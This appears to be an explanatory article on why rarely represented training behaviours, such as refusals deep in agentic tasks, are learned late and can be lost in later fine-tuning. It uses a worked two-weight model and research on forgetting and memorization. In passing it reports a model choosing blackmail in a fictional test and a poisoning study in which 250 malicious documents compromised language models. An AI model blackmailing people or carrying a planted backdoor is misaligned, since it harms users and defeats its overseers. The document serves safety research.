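# Why behaviors backed by rare training examples are learned late and lost early

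## What rarity does to learning and forgetting: terms and a small worked model

Machine learning models learn their behavior from examples, and every large training dataset contains far more examples of some behaviors than of others. In the training data for a language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant, the word "the" appears many millions of times, while a given surname may appear only twice. The "long tail" is the many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up much of the data. How well a model handles the long tail depends on how much training it needs to learn a behavior from few examples, and on whether it keeps that behavior when developers train it further on other data.

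Safety training data also has a long tail of rare cases. Suppose developers train an assistant to decline harmful requests, a behavior called refusal. Nearly all their examples are short English chats, such as one in which a user asks how to make a poison and the assistant declines. In a very few examples, the assistant is forty steps into a task, opening files and running programs, when it finds a harmful instruction in one of the files and refuses to follow it. After training, the assistant refuses reliably in chat. Whether it refuses at step forty depends on those few examples and on how much of what it learned from chat carries over.

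Something similar happened when Anthropic trained Claude 4. Nearly all of the training environments for harmlessness were chats in which the model made no tool calls (requests to outside programs). In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that such gaps largely explain why the model sometimes chose blackmail in a fictional test scenario. They hypothesize that when safety training barely covers a situation, a model tends to fall back on habits from its earlier training on general text.

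### How training changes a model

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training pairs each example with a target, which is the output the developers want, and the loss measures how far the actual output is from the target. Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce the loss. At each step, it computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, with the step size controlling how far.

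Training reduces a loss averaged over the data, so a kind of example that makes up one percent of the data supplies about one percent of the gradient that updates the weights. Each example's contribution also shrinks as the model's output nears the target.

Developers of language models apply this procedure in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to teach refusals and other safe behavior. The developers or their customers may later fine-tune the model again for a specific purpose, such as drafting contracts. Benign fine-tuning is later training of this kind on ordinary data with no harmful content, and it can still weaken refusals. All the stages adjust the same weights, and a later stage may contain few or none of the examples that an earlier stage relied on.

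A kind of example can be rare in its share or in its exposure count. Its share is the fraction of the training data that it makes up, and its exposure count is the number of times training has shown the model an example of that kind. If a developer adds a billion pages of ordinary text to a dataset that holds 300 refusals in tool-using tasks, the share of those refusals falls sharply, but their exposure count from one pass through the data is still 300. This difference matters in practice. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 malicious documents compromised models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

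### Two claims

One claim about rarity is that examples of a rare kind have later learning times than equally difficult examples of a common kind. An example's learning time is the training step, or the pass through the data, after which the model gets it right.

The other claim is that the rarity of a kind of example makes the model forget examples of that kind earlier. An example's forgetting time is the step or pass of later training after which the model gets it wrong, having once learned it.

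Either claim would explain an assistant that refuses in chat but complies in a long task, so a failure in deployment is not enough to tell which one is responsible, but the remedies differ. An assistant that never learned to refuse in long tasks needs more examples or more training on the ones it has. If it learned the behavior and then lost it, the later training caused the loss, and more examples at the start may or may not help. The claim about loss also requires a stricter test, because researchers must first show that the model learned both the rare and the common behavior, then train it on something else and measure how well it retains each.

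### A model with two weights

A very small model shows how the claims connect and where they come apart. It is an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

Take two inputs, one common and one rare. Each is a vector (a list of numbers) of length 1, and the two are orthogonal, meaning that they point in directions with nothing in common. The model has one weight for each direction, and its output on an input is simply the weight for that direction. Let an output of +1 stand for refusing and −1 for complying, with zero as the boundary. Both inputs are harmful requests, so both have the target +1, and both weights start at zero. The common input has a share of 0.99 and the rare input a share of 0.01. The loss is half the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the data:

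loss = 0.99 · ½(1 − w_common)² + 0.01 · ½(1 − w_rare)²

With a step size of 0.1, each step moves a weight by 0.1 times the share times the remaining gap to 1. The common weight thus closes 9.9 percent of its gap at every step and the rare weight 0.1 percent. To a close approximation, after t steps each weight stands at

w = 1 − exp(−0.1 · share · t)

The common weight reaches 0.9 after about 23 steps, when the rare weight is only at 0.02. The rare weight needs about 2,300 steps to reach 0.9. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, use the same arithmetic to explain why gradient descent is slow on infrequent words, and they point out that a larger step size cannot solve the problem. The most frequent kind of example limits the step size, because too large a step makes its weight unstable. Even at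 a step size of 1, where the common weight is almost fully learned after one step, the rare weight would need about 230 steps to reach 0.9.

An input with a share of 0.01 gets 23 exposures in 2,300 steps, while an input with a share of 0.99 gets about 23 in only 23 steps. In this worked model, each exposure teaches the same amount whether the input is rare or common, so both inputs are learned equally well after the same number of exposures. Rarity delays learning here only because those exposures take more steps to accumulate.

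### When training moves on to other data

If training stops at 1,000 steps, the common weight is effectively 1 and the rare weight, after ten exposures, is 0.63. The model refuses both requests, but by a smaller margin on the rare one. The margin is how strongly a model prefers the learned response over the alternative.

Fine-tuning then begins on a single new input with the target −1. This input might be a harmless request in the middle of a long tool-using task, where the right response is to comply and continue. It also has length 1, and it is orthogonal to the common input but has a cosine of 0.5 with the rare one. The cosine measures overlap, with 0 for orthogonal inputs and 1 for identical ones. Any movement along the new input's direction therefore changes the rare weight by half as much.

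At the start of fine-tuning, the output on the new input is 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.32. The target is −1, so gradient descent has to lower the output by 1.32. It does this by moving the weights 1.32 along the new direction, which lowers the rare weight by half as much, 0.66, from 0.63 to about −0.03. The rare weight crosses zero after about 32 steps, and from then on the model complies with the harmful request, even though the fine-tuning data never contained that request. This is interference, damage to a learned response caused by updates for other examples that push the same parameters the opposite way.

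The same fine-tuning reduces a fully learned weight from 1 to 0.25, which still favors refusal. With a cosine of 0, neither weight changes. For any cosine c and a new target of −1, a weight that starts at w ends at (1 − c²) · w − c, which gives the figures below. The last line shows the result when the new input has a target of +1 instead.

| Cosine with the new input | Target of the new input | End of a weight that starts at 0.63 | End of a weight that starts at 1 |
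|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | −1 | −0.47 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.97 | 1.25 |

The outcome depends on the number of exposures so far, the overlap with the later data, and whether the later data call for the opposite response. Share affects the outcome only through the number of exposures it allowed before fine-tuning started.

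#### Exposures so far

At a cosine of 0.5, a weight has to start above two thirds to stay positive. Ten exposures leave it just short of that level and eleven bring it there, so a difference that nobody would notice before fine-tuning decides whether the refusal survives. The half-learned weight falls by 0.66, less than the fully learned weight's 0.75, but it ends below zero because it started closer to zero. If training had continued until both original weights reached 1, an equal overlap with the new input would have reduced both to 0.25, and rarity would have made no difference to the loss. In this model, rarity hastens loss only when training stops before the rare examples are fully learned. With a long tail, training will nearly always stop too early for some kinds of example.

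The result changes a little if we measure the damage by the loss instead of the output. Lowering a fully learned weight by 0.1 raises the loss on its example by 0.005. Lowering the half-learned weight by the same amount raises the loss by 0.042, about eight times as much, because the loss curve is still sloped there and is flat at the minimum, where the fully learned weight sits.

Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured this slope in small image networks that learned one task and then another. In networks that had learned the old task well, the leftover gradient on that task was 4 to 7 percent of the size of the new task's gradient, compared with 94 percent in a network that had only half learned it, with 78 percent accuracy. On average, the weaker network lost 4.1 points of accuracy on the old task, while a network that had learned to classify the same images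 with 97 percent accuracy lost 0.7 points. In a harder setting, where both tasks shared the same outputs, the losses were much closer, at 21.2 and 18.6 points. The experiment tests half-learning and is only indirectly relevant to rarity, because doubling the weaker network's training did not improve it, which shows that it was limited by ability rather than by a lack of examples.

If half-learned responses are the vulnerable ones, a model should tend to forget early what it learned late, and several experiments support this. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, trained ten image classifiers on half the classes of a standard photograph collection and then on the other half. The networks mostly still classified the images they had learned quickly correctly, but often misclassified the slowly learned ones as soon as the classes changed. The correlation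 was 0.995, but it was calculated from averages over groups of images, which smooth out differences between individual images. In ordinary training, where the data did not change, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, found a rank correlation of 0.56 between how late a network first learned an example and how often it later got that example wrong. For language models, *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) reports a consistent but modest correlation in the same direction.

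These three studies are not evidence that networks forget rare examples sooner. They measured how late a network learned an example, and a network can also learn an example late because its label is wrong or its picture is confusing. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) varied rarity directly and found that the size of an image's subgroup strongly predicted when the network learned the image but hardly predicted when the network forgot it.

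#### Overlap, and the response that later data call for

Overlap matters most in the table. Even the half-learned refusal survives at a cosine of 0.25, while the fully learned one is lost at 0.75. This can help rare examples, because a behavior tied to a very unusual setting may lie in a direction that later data barely affects, so it can last a long time despite a slim margin.

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) gives the general theory for linear models, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs. Evron and colleagues study a model that fits each task completely before starting the next. When each task consists of one example, their update gives the same end point as the fine-tuning above. After one pass over two tasks, they find no forgetting if the inputs are orthogonal or overlap completely, and the most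 forgetting if the inputs are 45 degrees apart.

The absence of forgetting at full overlap follows from the assumption that a single set of weights can satisfy both tasks. Identical inputs must then have identical targets, so training on one also fits the other. In the worked model the targets are opposite, so more overlap does more harm, and full overlap would overwrite the refusal completely, taking it to −1. The effect of overlap on an old behavior therefore depends on the targets in the later data. In the last line of the table, where the cosine is still 0.5, new data with the target +1 raise the half-learned weight from 0.63 to 0.97.

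The theory also helps show that interference can occur even when the weights could fit both the rare example and the new one. When the cosine between their inputs is 0.5, both fit if the rare weight stays at 1 and the part of the new input that the rare input does not share gets a weight of about −1.7. Gradient descent does not reach this solution because it makes the smallest weight change that fits the new target, and nothing in the fine-tuning data keeps the rare weight at 1.

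It is unsettled how far this carries over to real networks. Cao, Cheng and Shen note in *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) that most theoretical analyses of forgetting concern linear models or close relatives of them, and that results on task similarity conflict. Some studies find the most forgetting at intermediate similarity, as Evron and colleagues do after a single pass. Another finds that forgetting grows steadily as tasks become more alike, a result that Evron and colleagues attribute to a loose upper bound.

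### What the small model leaves out

The model's largest omission is generalization between examples. Its inputs are orthogonal, so training on a million refusals in chat would not strengthen the refusal in the long task. But real inputs share features. For example, a request for a poison recipe is recognizably the same request in a chat window and in a file. If the common and rare inputs had a cosine of 0.5, training on the common one alone would bring the output on the rare one to 0.5. Counting only one narrow kind of example can therefore understate how much training supports a behavior.

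Shared features also determine what counts as a kind of example. In the worked model, every rare example is the same vector, so each exposure builds on the ones before it. Kunstner and colleagues observe that one can construct a dataset with very unequal classes, but with every example nearly orthogonal to every other, and that gradient descent then fits all the classes fast. Learning one example in such a dataset barely helps with the others, so membership in a large class brings no advantage.

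The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters a great deal. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which scales the change to each weight separately. Adam behaves much like sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. In the worked model, sign descent with moves of 0.01 would bring both weights to 0.9 after 90 steps, so the rare one would no longer be delayed.

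Kunstner and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They sorted the words by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. Plain gradient descent, run on small random batches, made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. To check that the imbalance was responsible, they built an image dataset in which half the images came from ten classes of about 5,000 each, and the other half from about 10,000 artificial classes of five each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves.

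*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) extends the two-weight arithmetic to a whole vocabulary, using a model that predicts each word from the one before. Each word's learning rate is again its frequency. When word frequencies follow the pattern typical of text, the number of steps gradient descent needs for a good fit grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, it grows with the square root of vocabulary size, which makes sign descent about a hundred times faster at common vocabulary sizes. The hundredfold delay in the worked model therefore probably overstates the delay in a language model trained with Adam, at least in fitting the training data.

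### Depth and the order of learning

The worked model has a single layer of weights, while modern networks have many. The classical result on how depth affects the order of learning is for deep linear networks, which apply several layers of weights in sequence with no nonlinear function between them. These networks can only compute functions that a single layer could also compute, but they learn them differently.

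Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of two layers of weights exactly. They split the relation between inputs and targets into separate patterns, each with a strength s that measures how strongly the pattern shows up in the training data as a whole. If u is how much of a pattern the network has learned so far, then u grows at a rate proportional to u · (s − u). The factor u is there because the two layers multiply each other: while both are near zero, neither gives the other much to work with. Learning therefore begins with a long plateau, rises suddenly, and levels off at s. The time that this takes is roughly

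t = (τ / s) · ln(s / ε)

where τ is a constant set by the step size and ε is the small value at which u starts. Stronger patterns come first, and learning time is close to inversely proportional to strength. With ε at 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 takes about 7 units of τ, and a pattern of strength 0.1 takes about 46.

This delay adds to the one in the worked model. Saxe and colleagues assume inputs that vary equally in every direction, which removes the imbalance that held back the rare weight. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that a single layer learns all patterns at about the same time under this assumption. So depth can make a network learn weak patterns last even when its inputs are balanced.

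The later paper also explains what makes a pattern strong. In a dataset of living things and their properties, the distinction between animals and plants draws on every item, while the distinction between birds and fish draws only on the animals. A deep network learns the broad distinction first, so a rare example can be learned early if a broad pattern covers it. The refusal at step forty may need little learning beyond the general pattern of declining harmful requests. If the network treats long tasks as a separate case, however, the refusal may depend on a finer pattern that is learned later. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a nonlinear network on the same task, but they caution that the match probably depends on the problem.

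## Image classifiers: rare pictures are learned late but not always forgotten early

Researchers first tracked the learning and forgetting of individual examples in image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Classifiers suit this work because each answer is either right or wrong, and because training one takes little enough compute that researchers can train hundreds and compare them.

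### Forgetting while the pictures stay in the data

Toneva and colleagues asked whether a network forgets examples even during ordinary training, when the data never change. They defined a forgetting event as the network classifying a picture correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next. Checking every picture after every update would have taken too much computation, so they checked each picture only when it came up again in training. Their counts are therefore lower bounds. They called a picture unforgettable if the network learned it and never got it wrong afterwards.

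In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 91.7 percent of the pictures were unforgettable in all five training runs. The figure fell to 75.3 percent when the researchers scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, it was 31.3 percent. The networks tended to forget the same pictures from run to run, with a correlation of 0.89. Chance explains little of the forgetting, since no picture had more than two forgetting events when the researchers replaced the real updates with shuffled ones of similar size.

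The rank correlation of 0.56 between late learning and frequent forgetting comes from these runs. A rank correlation compares two orderings, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, so at 0.56 the network could have learned many pictures late and still kept them. The pictures it forgot most often looked unusual, such as a truck against a brown background, while a typical unforgettable picture showed a plane in a clear sky. This suggests that the forgotten pictures were rare, but the researchers judged this by eye and did not count similar pictures in the data. Wrong labels also made pictures easier to forget. After the researchers randomly changed 20 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10, the network forgot the mislabeled pictures most often, and none of them was unforgettable.

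One of their experiments comes closer to fine-tuning. They took 5,000 unforgettable pictures and 5,000 that the network had forgotten at least once, and trained on the two sets in turn, for 20 passes at a time. While the network trained on the unforgettable set, its accuracy on the other set fell sharply, by more than it did when they split the pictures at random. While it trained on the forgotten pictures, its accuracy on the unforgettable ones barely fell. This is probably because an ordinary picture of a plane shares features with nearly every other plane, including the odd ones, so training on odd planes also reinforces what the network learned from the ordinary one, while training on ordinary planes helps less with the odd ones.

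The often-forgotten pictures were also the useful ones. Toneva and colleagues could delete the least-forgotten 30 percent of CIFAR-10 without lowering accuracy on new pictures, whereas random deletions soon lowered it. When they deleted blocks of 5,000 pictures, accuracy generally fell further if the blocks had more forgetting events. But the drop was smaller again for the most-forgotten pictures, probably because many of them were mislabeled or strange.

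### Different networks learn in a similar order

*Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) found that separately trained copies of a network learn most pictures at about the same point in training, which suggests that the timing doesn't depend mostly on the luck of a particular run. The study trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The copies had different random starting weights and saw the pictures in different orders. After each pass through the data, nearly every picture was classified correctly by almost all copies or by almost none, and as training went on, pictures jumped from one extreme to the other. If the copies had learned independently, most pictures would have been right in some copies and wrong in others.

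Averaging these fractions over training gives each picture a score for how early networks learn it. The scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. ResNet-50's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of DenseNet, another modern design, and still 0.87 with those of AlexNet, an older design with nearly twice the error rate. ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that AlexNet could also learn, then learned others.

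The order depends on the learning method, the labels and the rest of the dataset, as well as on the pictures themselves. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that correlated only 0.35 with that of neural networks. The order shared by neural networks also disappeared when the researchers assigned labels at random, so that the networks could only memorize. Hacohen and colleagues leave open what makes a picture easy, but they found that the same picture can be easy in one dataset and hard in another. Exposure count would produce this effect, because it depends on what else the dataset contains, but so would a change in the classes that the network has to tell apart.

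Forgetting seems to be less consistent than learning. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two pretrained networks of different designs on retinal scans and on photographs of birds, and estimated how quickly each network forgot each picture after first classifying it correctly. The rank correlation of these forgetting speeds was 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of the same design, and only 0.30 between the two designs on the retinal scans. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Hacohen and colleagues, who removed much of the noise of single runs by averaging over many networks.

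Most of the forgetting that Daga and Ramu saw was also temporary. The network got fewer than 1 percent of the pictures right for a while and then wrong for good. It usually relearned the others it forgot, as expected when every pass shows it the correct answer again. Forgetting events in a fixed dataset therefore show which responses are unstable, but they are weaker evidence about which responses a network will lose once their examples are gone.

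### Why a classifier has to memorize rare pictures

The usefulness of the often-forgotten pictures fits a theory that Feldman (2019) proposed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* to explain why classifiers often reach 95 to 100 percent accuracy on their training pictures but only 50 to 80 percent on new ones. To score that high on the training pictures, they must fit many odd and even mislabeled ones individually. Feldman argued that a learner cannot do well on long-tailed data without such fitting, which statisticians had traditionally treated as a fault.

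His memorization score measures how much a network's answer on a training example depends on having that example in the data:

score = P(right, if trained with the example) − P(right, if trained without it)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If 95 of 100 networks get a picture right when it is in the training set, and 20 of 100 get it right when only that picture is left out, its score is 0.75. A typical picture of a cat scores close to zero, because networks can learn to label it from the other cat pictures.

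The argument for memorizing starts from the long tail of rare kinds of picture. A class such as "bird" contains many kinds, which differ in species, angle, distance and background. Suppose a learner cannot reliably classify a kind until it has seen at least one example. Many kinds will appear exactly once in a dataset, and Feldman calls these examples singletons. If nothing else in the data predicts a singleton's label, the learner can get the label right only by memorizing it.

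The benefit of memorizing a singleton, the only training picture of its kind, depends on how common that kind is in the world. If the kind makes up about one in n of all pictures, the learner will meet it again at that rate and can use the memorized label. If the kind hardly ever recurs, the learner gains nothing. But a single picture does not show how common its kind is. A learner that skips singletons also gives up on kinds that are merely uncommon, and in a long-tailed distribution those add up to a substantial part of all future pictures. The best policy is therefore to memorize every singleton, including the useless ones. The learner should also memorize some mislabeled pictures, provided that labels are usually right. When a kind has many training pictures, the learner can infer the correct label from similar ones and does not need to memorize.

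Feldman's main theorem puts a price on each omission:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average true frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once in the dataset. Feldman calculates τ for 50,000 pictures drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the pictures are the only one of their kind in the dataset, and τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that fits none of these pictures has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the minimum. With ten equally common classes, that minimum would be around 15 percent.

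Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real data. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 percent of the data, because retraining a network without each individual picture would have taken millions of runs. To score how much each picture was memorized, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. In ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training pictures had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing these pictures lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing an equal number chosen at random.

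The theory also predicts that a memorized picture should help with new pictures of its own kind and with little else. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which including one training picture raised accuracy on one test picture by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they found 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test pictures, 774 of which depended this strongly on just one training picture. When they removed the training pictures in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72 to 45 percent, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall test accuracy. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates, an accident of how people collected the photographs, but more than 80 percent of the pairs were weaker and usually showed similar objects in different photographs.

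Later work has extended the theory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes an information-theoretic proof that accurate learning requires memorizing singletons, but notes that it is unclear how well such results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of long-tail features.

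Feldman's theory is about accuracy at the end of training. It does not predict when examples are learned or what happens when training moves on to other data. But it implies that a network's response to a rare kind of input can depend on a single example.

### Pruning and the loss of rare examples

Feldman expected that anything that limits memorization, such as model compression, would harm infrequent groups most. Pruning, a common form of compression, sets a network's smallest weights to zero. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that the harm from pruning is very uneven. Removing 90 percent of the weights lowered average accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.7 to 72.6 percent, but in 637 of the thousand classes the change differed significantly from the average, and the losses were more concentrated than the gains.

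The researchers then picked out the test pictures on which the most common answer of 30 pruned networks differed from that of 30 unpruned ones. These made up about a tenth of the test set, and an unpruned network got only 40 percent right. Participants in an 85-person study judged that 20 percent of the affected pictures had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of the others. About 44 percent of the affected pictures required a fine distinction, such as one between two species of crab, compared with 9 percent of the others. Pruning therefore reduces accuracy on pictures that are hard for several reasons, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of rarity.

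*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) studied rarity more directly, using networks trained to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Blond women made up 14 percent of the training pictures and blond men 0.85 percent. Unpruned networks missed 19 percent of the blond women and 63 percent of the blond men, so they had learned the rare group much less well.

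Whether pruning then hurt the rare group more depends on the measure. Removing 95 percent of the weights raised the false positive rate by a relative 50 percent among men and 6 percent among women. The researchers link this difference to the scarcity of blond men, although a false positive among men is a man without blond hair whom the network calls blond, and so not a member of the rare group. The share of blond men that the networks missed rose from 63 to about 68 percent, while the share of blond women they missed rose more, from 19 to about 27 percent. Relative to the number of pictures that the unpruned networks got right, however, the loss is about 14 percent for blond men and just under 10 percent for blond women. This last measure is the closest to forgetting, and it gives modest support to the idea that rare examples are more fragile.

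In both studies, the researchers removed weights gradually during training and compared the pruned networks with separate unpruned ones, so a pruned network may never have learned the pictures it gets wrong. Quantization, which stores each weight with less precision, is a cleaner test of whether networks lose what they learned, because the researchers applied it after training. It did less damage than pruning, with between 58 and 144 ImageNet classes changing significantly, depending on the method.

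### Training on one half of the data, then the other

Maini and colleagues designed an experiment that separates learning from forgetting. They split a dataset at random into two halves and trained a network on the first half until it classified every picture correctly. They then continued training on the second half alone, while still testing the network on the first. For each picture in the first half, they recorded when the network learned it in the first stage and when it forgot it in the second. Because the network classifies all of these pictures correctly at the start of the second stage, a picture it never learned cannot be mistaken for one it forgot.

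To vary rarity, the researchers used CIFAR-100, which groups 100 narrow classes into 20 broad ones. "Trees", for example, covers maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. The network had to name only the broad class. Within each broad class, the researchers gave the five narrow classes 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 pictures. They ran the experiment 20 times, redrawing the pictures and changing which narrow class was rarest for each run, so that differences in inherent difficulty would average out. The number of pictures in a narrow class strongly predicted its learning time but hardly predicted its forgetting time.

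The effect on learning time appeared only with these controls. Maini and colleagues first tried photographs of people and buses sorted by viewpoint. Front views of buses, for example, were common and rear views were rare. They found no strong link between how common a viewpoint was and how quickly the network learned it. They suspect that other differences between the pictures hid the effect, since a rare kind of picture can still be simple. Rarity delays learning when other things are equal, but in natural data these other differences can matter more.

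The finding of no effect on forgetting is also limited. The random split put about half of each rare group into each half of the data, so even the smallest groups had about 16 pictures in the second stage. These would have refreshed what the network had learned from the first 16. The experiment therefore shows that a network can retain a rare kind of picture when later training includes it in the same small proportion, but it does not test later training without that kind.

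Wrong labels gave a very different result. In CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of the labels changed, the network learned many mislabeled pictures as early as correctly labeled ones. In the second stage it forgot the mislabeled pictures quickly, but never forgot a large part of the correctly labeled ones. Ranking pictures by forgetting time placed a randomly chosen mislabeled picture ahead of a randomly chosen correct one about 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for learning time. The same method worked on text. When the researchers fine-tuned a language model called BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, the earliest-forgotten sentences they list all had wrong labels, including "Lacks depth", which the dataset marked as positive.

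Difficulty did not lead to early forgetting either. In a mixture of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the network learned the more complex photographs later than the digits but was hardly more likely to forget them. A model can learn an example late and still keep it. This is one reason the correlations between late learning and forgetting in a fixed dataset poorly predict what happens after the data change.

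*A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) found a different pattern in models that generate rows of tabular data. The 5 percent of training rows that the models memorized most were memorized early, and the models also forgot them earlier and more often than other rows. The difference in timing was small, though. Also, memorization in a generative model usually means reproducing a training row almost exactly, which Feldman's score does not measure.

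How much a network forgets depends on the step size in the second stage. Maini and colleagues found that with very small steps the network learned the new half and forgot little of the old one, and they warn that very large steps can make it forget everything. The optimizer affected learning more than forgetting. With Adam, the network learned correct and mislabeled pictures at about the same time, but it still forgot the mislabeled ones first.

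### Why the network forgets contradicted examples first

Maini and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a linear classifier with many more weights than examples. The first half of the data contains one mislabeled example from a large group and one rare example, the only member of its group. The second half contains only correctly labeled members of the large groups. Each example is its group's signal plus random noise. The signal is a direction that identifies the group's members, and the signals of different groups are orthogonal.

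After the first stage, the mislabeled and the rare example both lie right at the edge of what the classifier separates, and so they begin the second stage with about the same margin. If the first stage lasted T steps, that margin is roughly log T. Leaving out a small constant, the margins then develop as follows:

mislabeled example: log T − S · B + noise

rare example: log T + noise

S is the strength of the signal in the mislabeled example's group. B measures how much second-stage training has pushed on that group, and it grows as training continues. Every correctly labeled neighbor carries the same signal as the mislabeled example but has the opposite label, so each update for a neighbor lowers the mislabeled example's margin. The rare example shares no signal with anything in the second half, so updates reach it only through chance overlaps in the noise, which raise its margin about as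 often as they lower it. In terms of the worked linear model, the rare example has a cosine near 0 with the later data, while the mislabeled one has a high cosine and an opposite target.

According to one theorem, at some point in the second stage the classifier has very probably forgotten the mislabeled example but not the rare one. This becomes more likely as the number of input dimensions grows, because random directions overlap less in higher dimensions.

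The other theorem describes what happens if the second stage never ends. The classifier approaches a solution that depends only on the second half of the data. It gives the mislabeled example its true label, but has only a 50% chance of classifying the rare example correctly, because nothing in the second half bears on it. Old examples from a large group stay correctly classified because the second half includes new data from that group, even if the signal in it is weak. If the second stage left out a common group as well, then by the same reasoning the classifier would have only a 50% chance of being right on each of that group's examples.

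This suggests that rarity could speed up forgetting without making a response any weaker. When later training data come from the same source, common kinds of picture will almost certainly appear in them, but a kind with only one or two examples may be missing by chance. If a dataset is split in half, a kind with a single example will be missing from one of the halves.

In a further simulation, Maini and colleagues moved the mislabeled examples into rare groups, where they had almost no neighbors with correct labels. The network then forgot them about as slowly as it forgot correctly labeled rare examples, which confirms that the neighbors affect how quickly mislabeled examples are forgotten. This is expected from Feldman's argument, because a learner can't tell a wrong label from a correct one when the example is the only one in its group.

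A network can forget a picture early even if its label is correct. Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes and looked at what it forgot first. The pictures it forgot earliest included horses against the sky and airplanes against green backgrounds. The network had apparently come to rely on the background, and most pictures with sky in them presumably showed airplanes, so training on more airplanes would make it more likely to mislabel a horse under a blue sky. Such pictures are probably rare, but the network likely forgot them early because they conflicted with more common pictures.

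### Is a rare refusal isolated or contradicted?

None of these experiments involved refusals, so applying their results to refusals is an inference. How quickly a refusal fades probably depends on what the later training contains. The assistant described earlier learned from a few examples to refuse a harmful instruction at step forty. If a customer then fine-tunes it on short chats about contracts, little in the new data resembles that situation. The refusal would be like the isolated rare picture and would probably fade slowly.

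If the customer instead fine-tunes the assistant on thousands of long tasks whose instructions are all harmless, the new examples share the setting of the rare refusal but call for the opposite response, as in the worked model. The refusal would then be like the horse under a blue sky, which is labeled correctly but has a background that nearly always goes with the other answer.

The damage from this would depend on which features the model relies on. Nothing in a mislabeled picture justifies its label, but a harmful instruction differs in content from a harmless one. A model that bases its refusals mainly on content could therefore learn to comply in thousands of harmless tasks and still refuse the harmful one. A model that has learned to associate refusing with chat and complying with tool use would lose the refusal quickly. The number of refusals in the original training data could influence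 which of these a model learns, since a handful of examples from long tasks would do little to teach it to separate the content from the setting.

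## Rare words: when language models learn them and whether late learning predicts forgetting

Some words are far more common than others, so ordinary text already contains the rare and common examples that researchers had to construct for image classifiers. A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and at every position it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers can save copies of a model throughout pretraining and check what probability each copy assigns to the actual next token. Chang, Tu and Bergen did this for a million tokens in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023). They measured how late the model learned each token and, separately, how much its predictions of that token later got worse.

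### Five training runs and a million tokens

Chang and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model five times on the same 5.1 billion tokens of English web text, with different random starting weights and a different text order each time. Each run lasted a million steps, or about six and a half passes through the text. They saved 222 checkpoints (copies of the model) per run, about 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 steps apart at the end. They tested the models on ten tokens from each of 100,000 passages that the models never trained on.

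Their basic measure is surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(the actual next token)

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token has a surprisal of about 15.6 bits.

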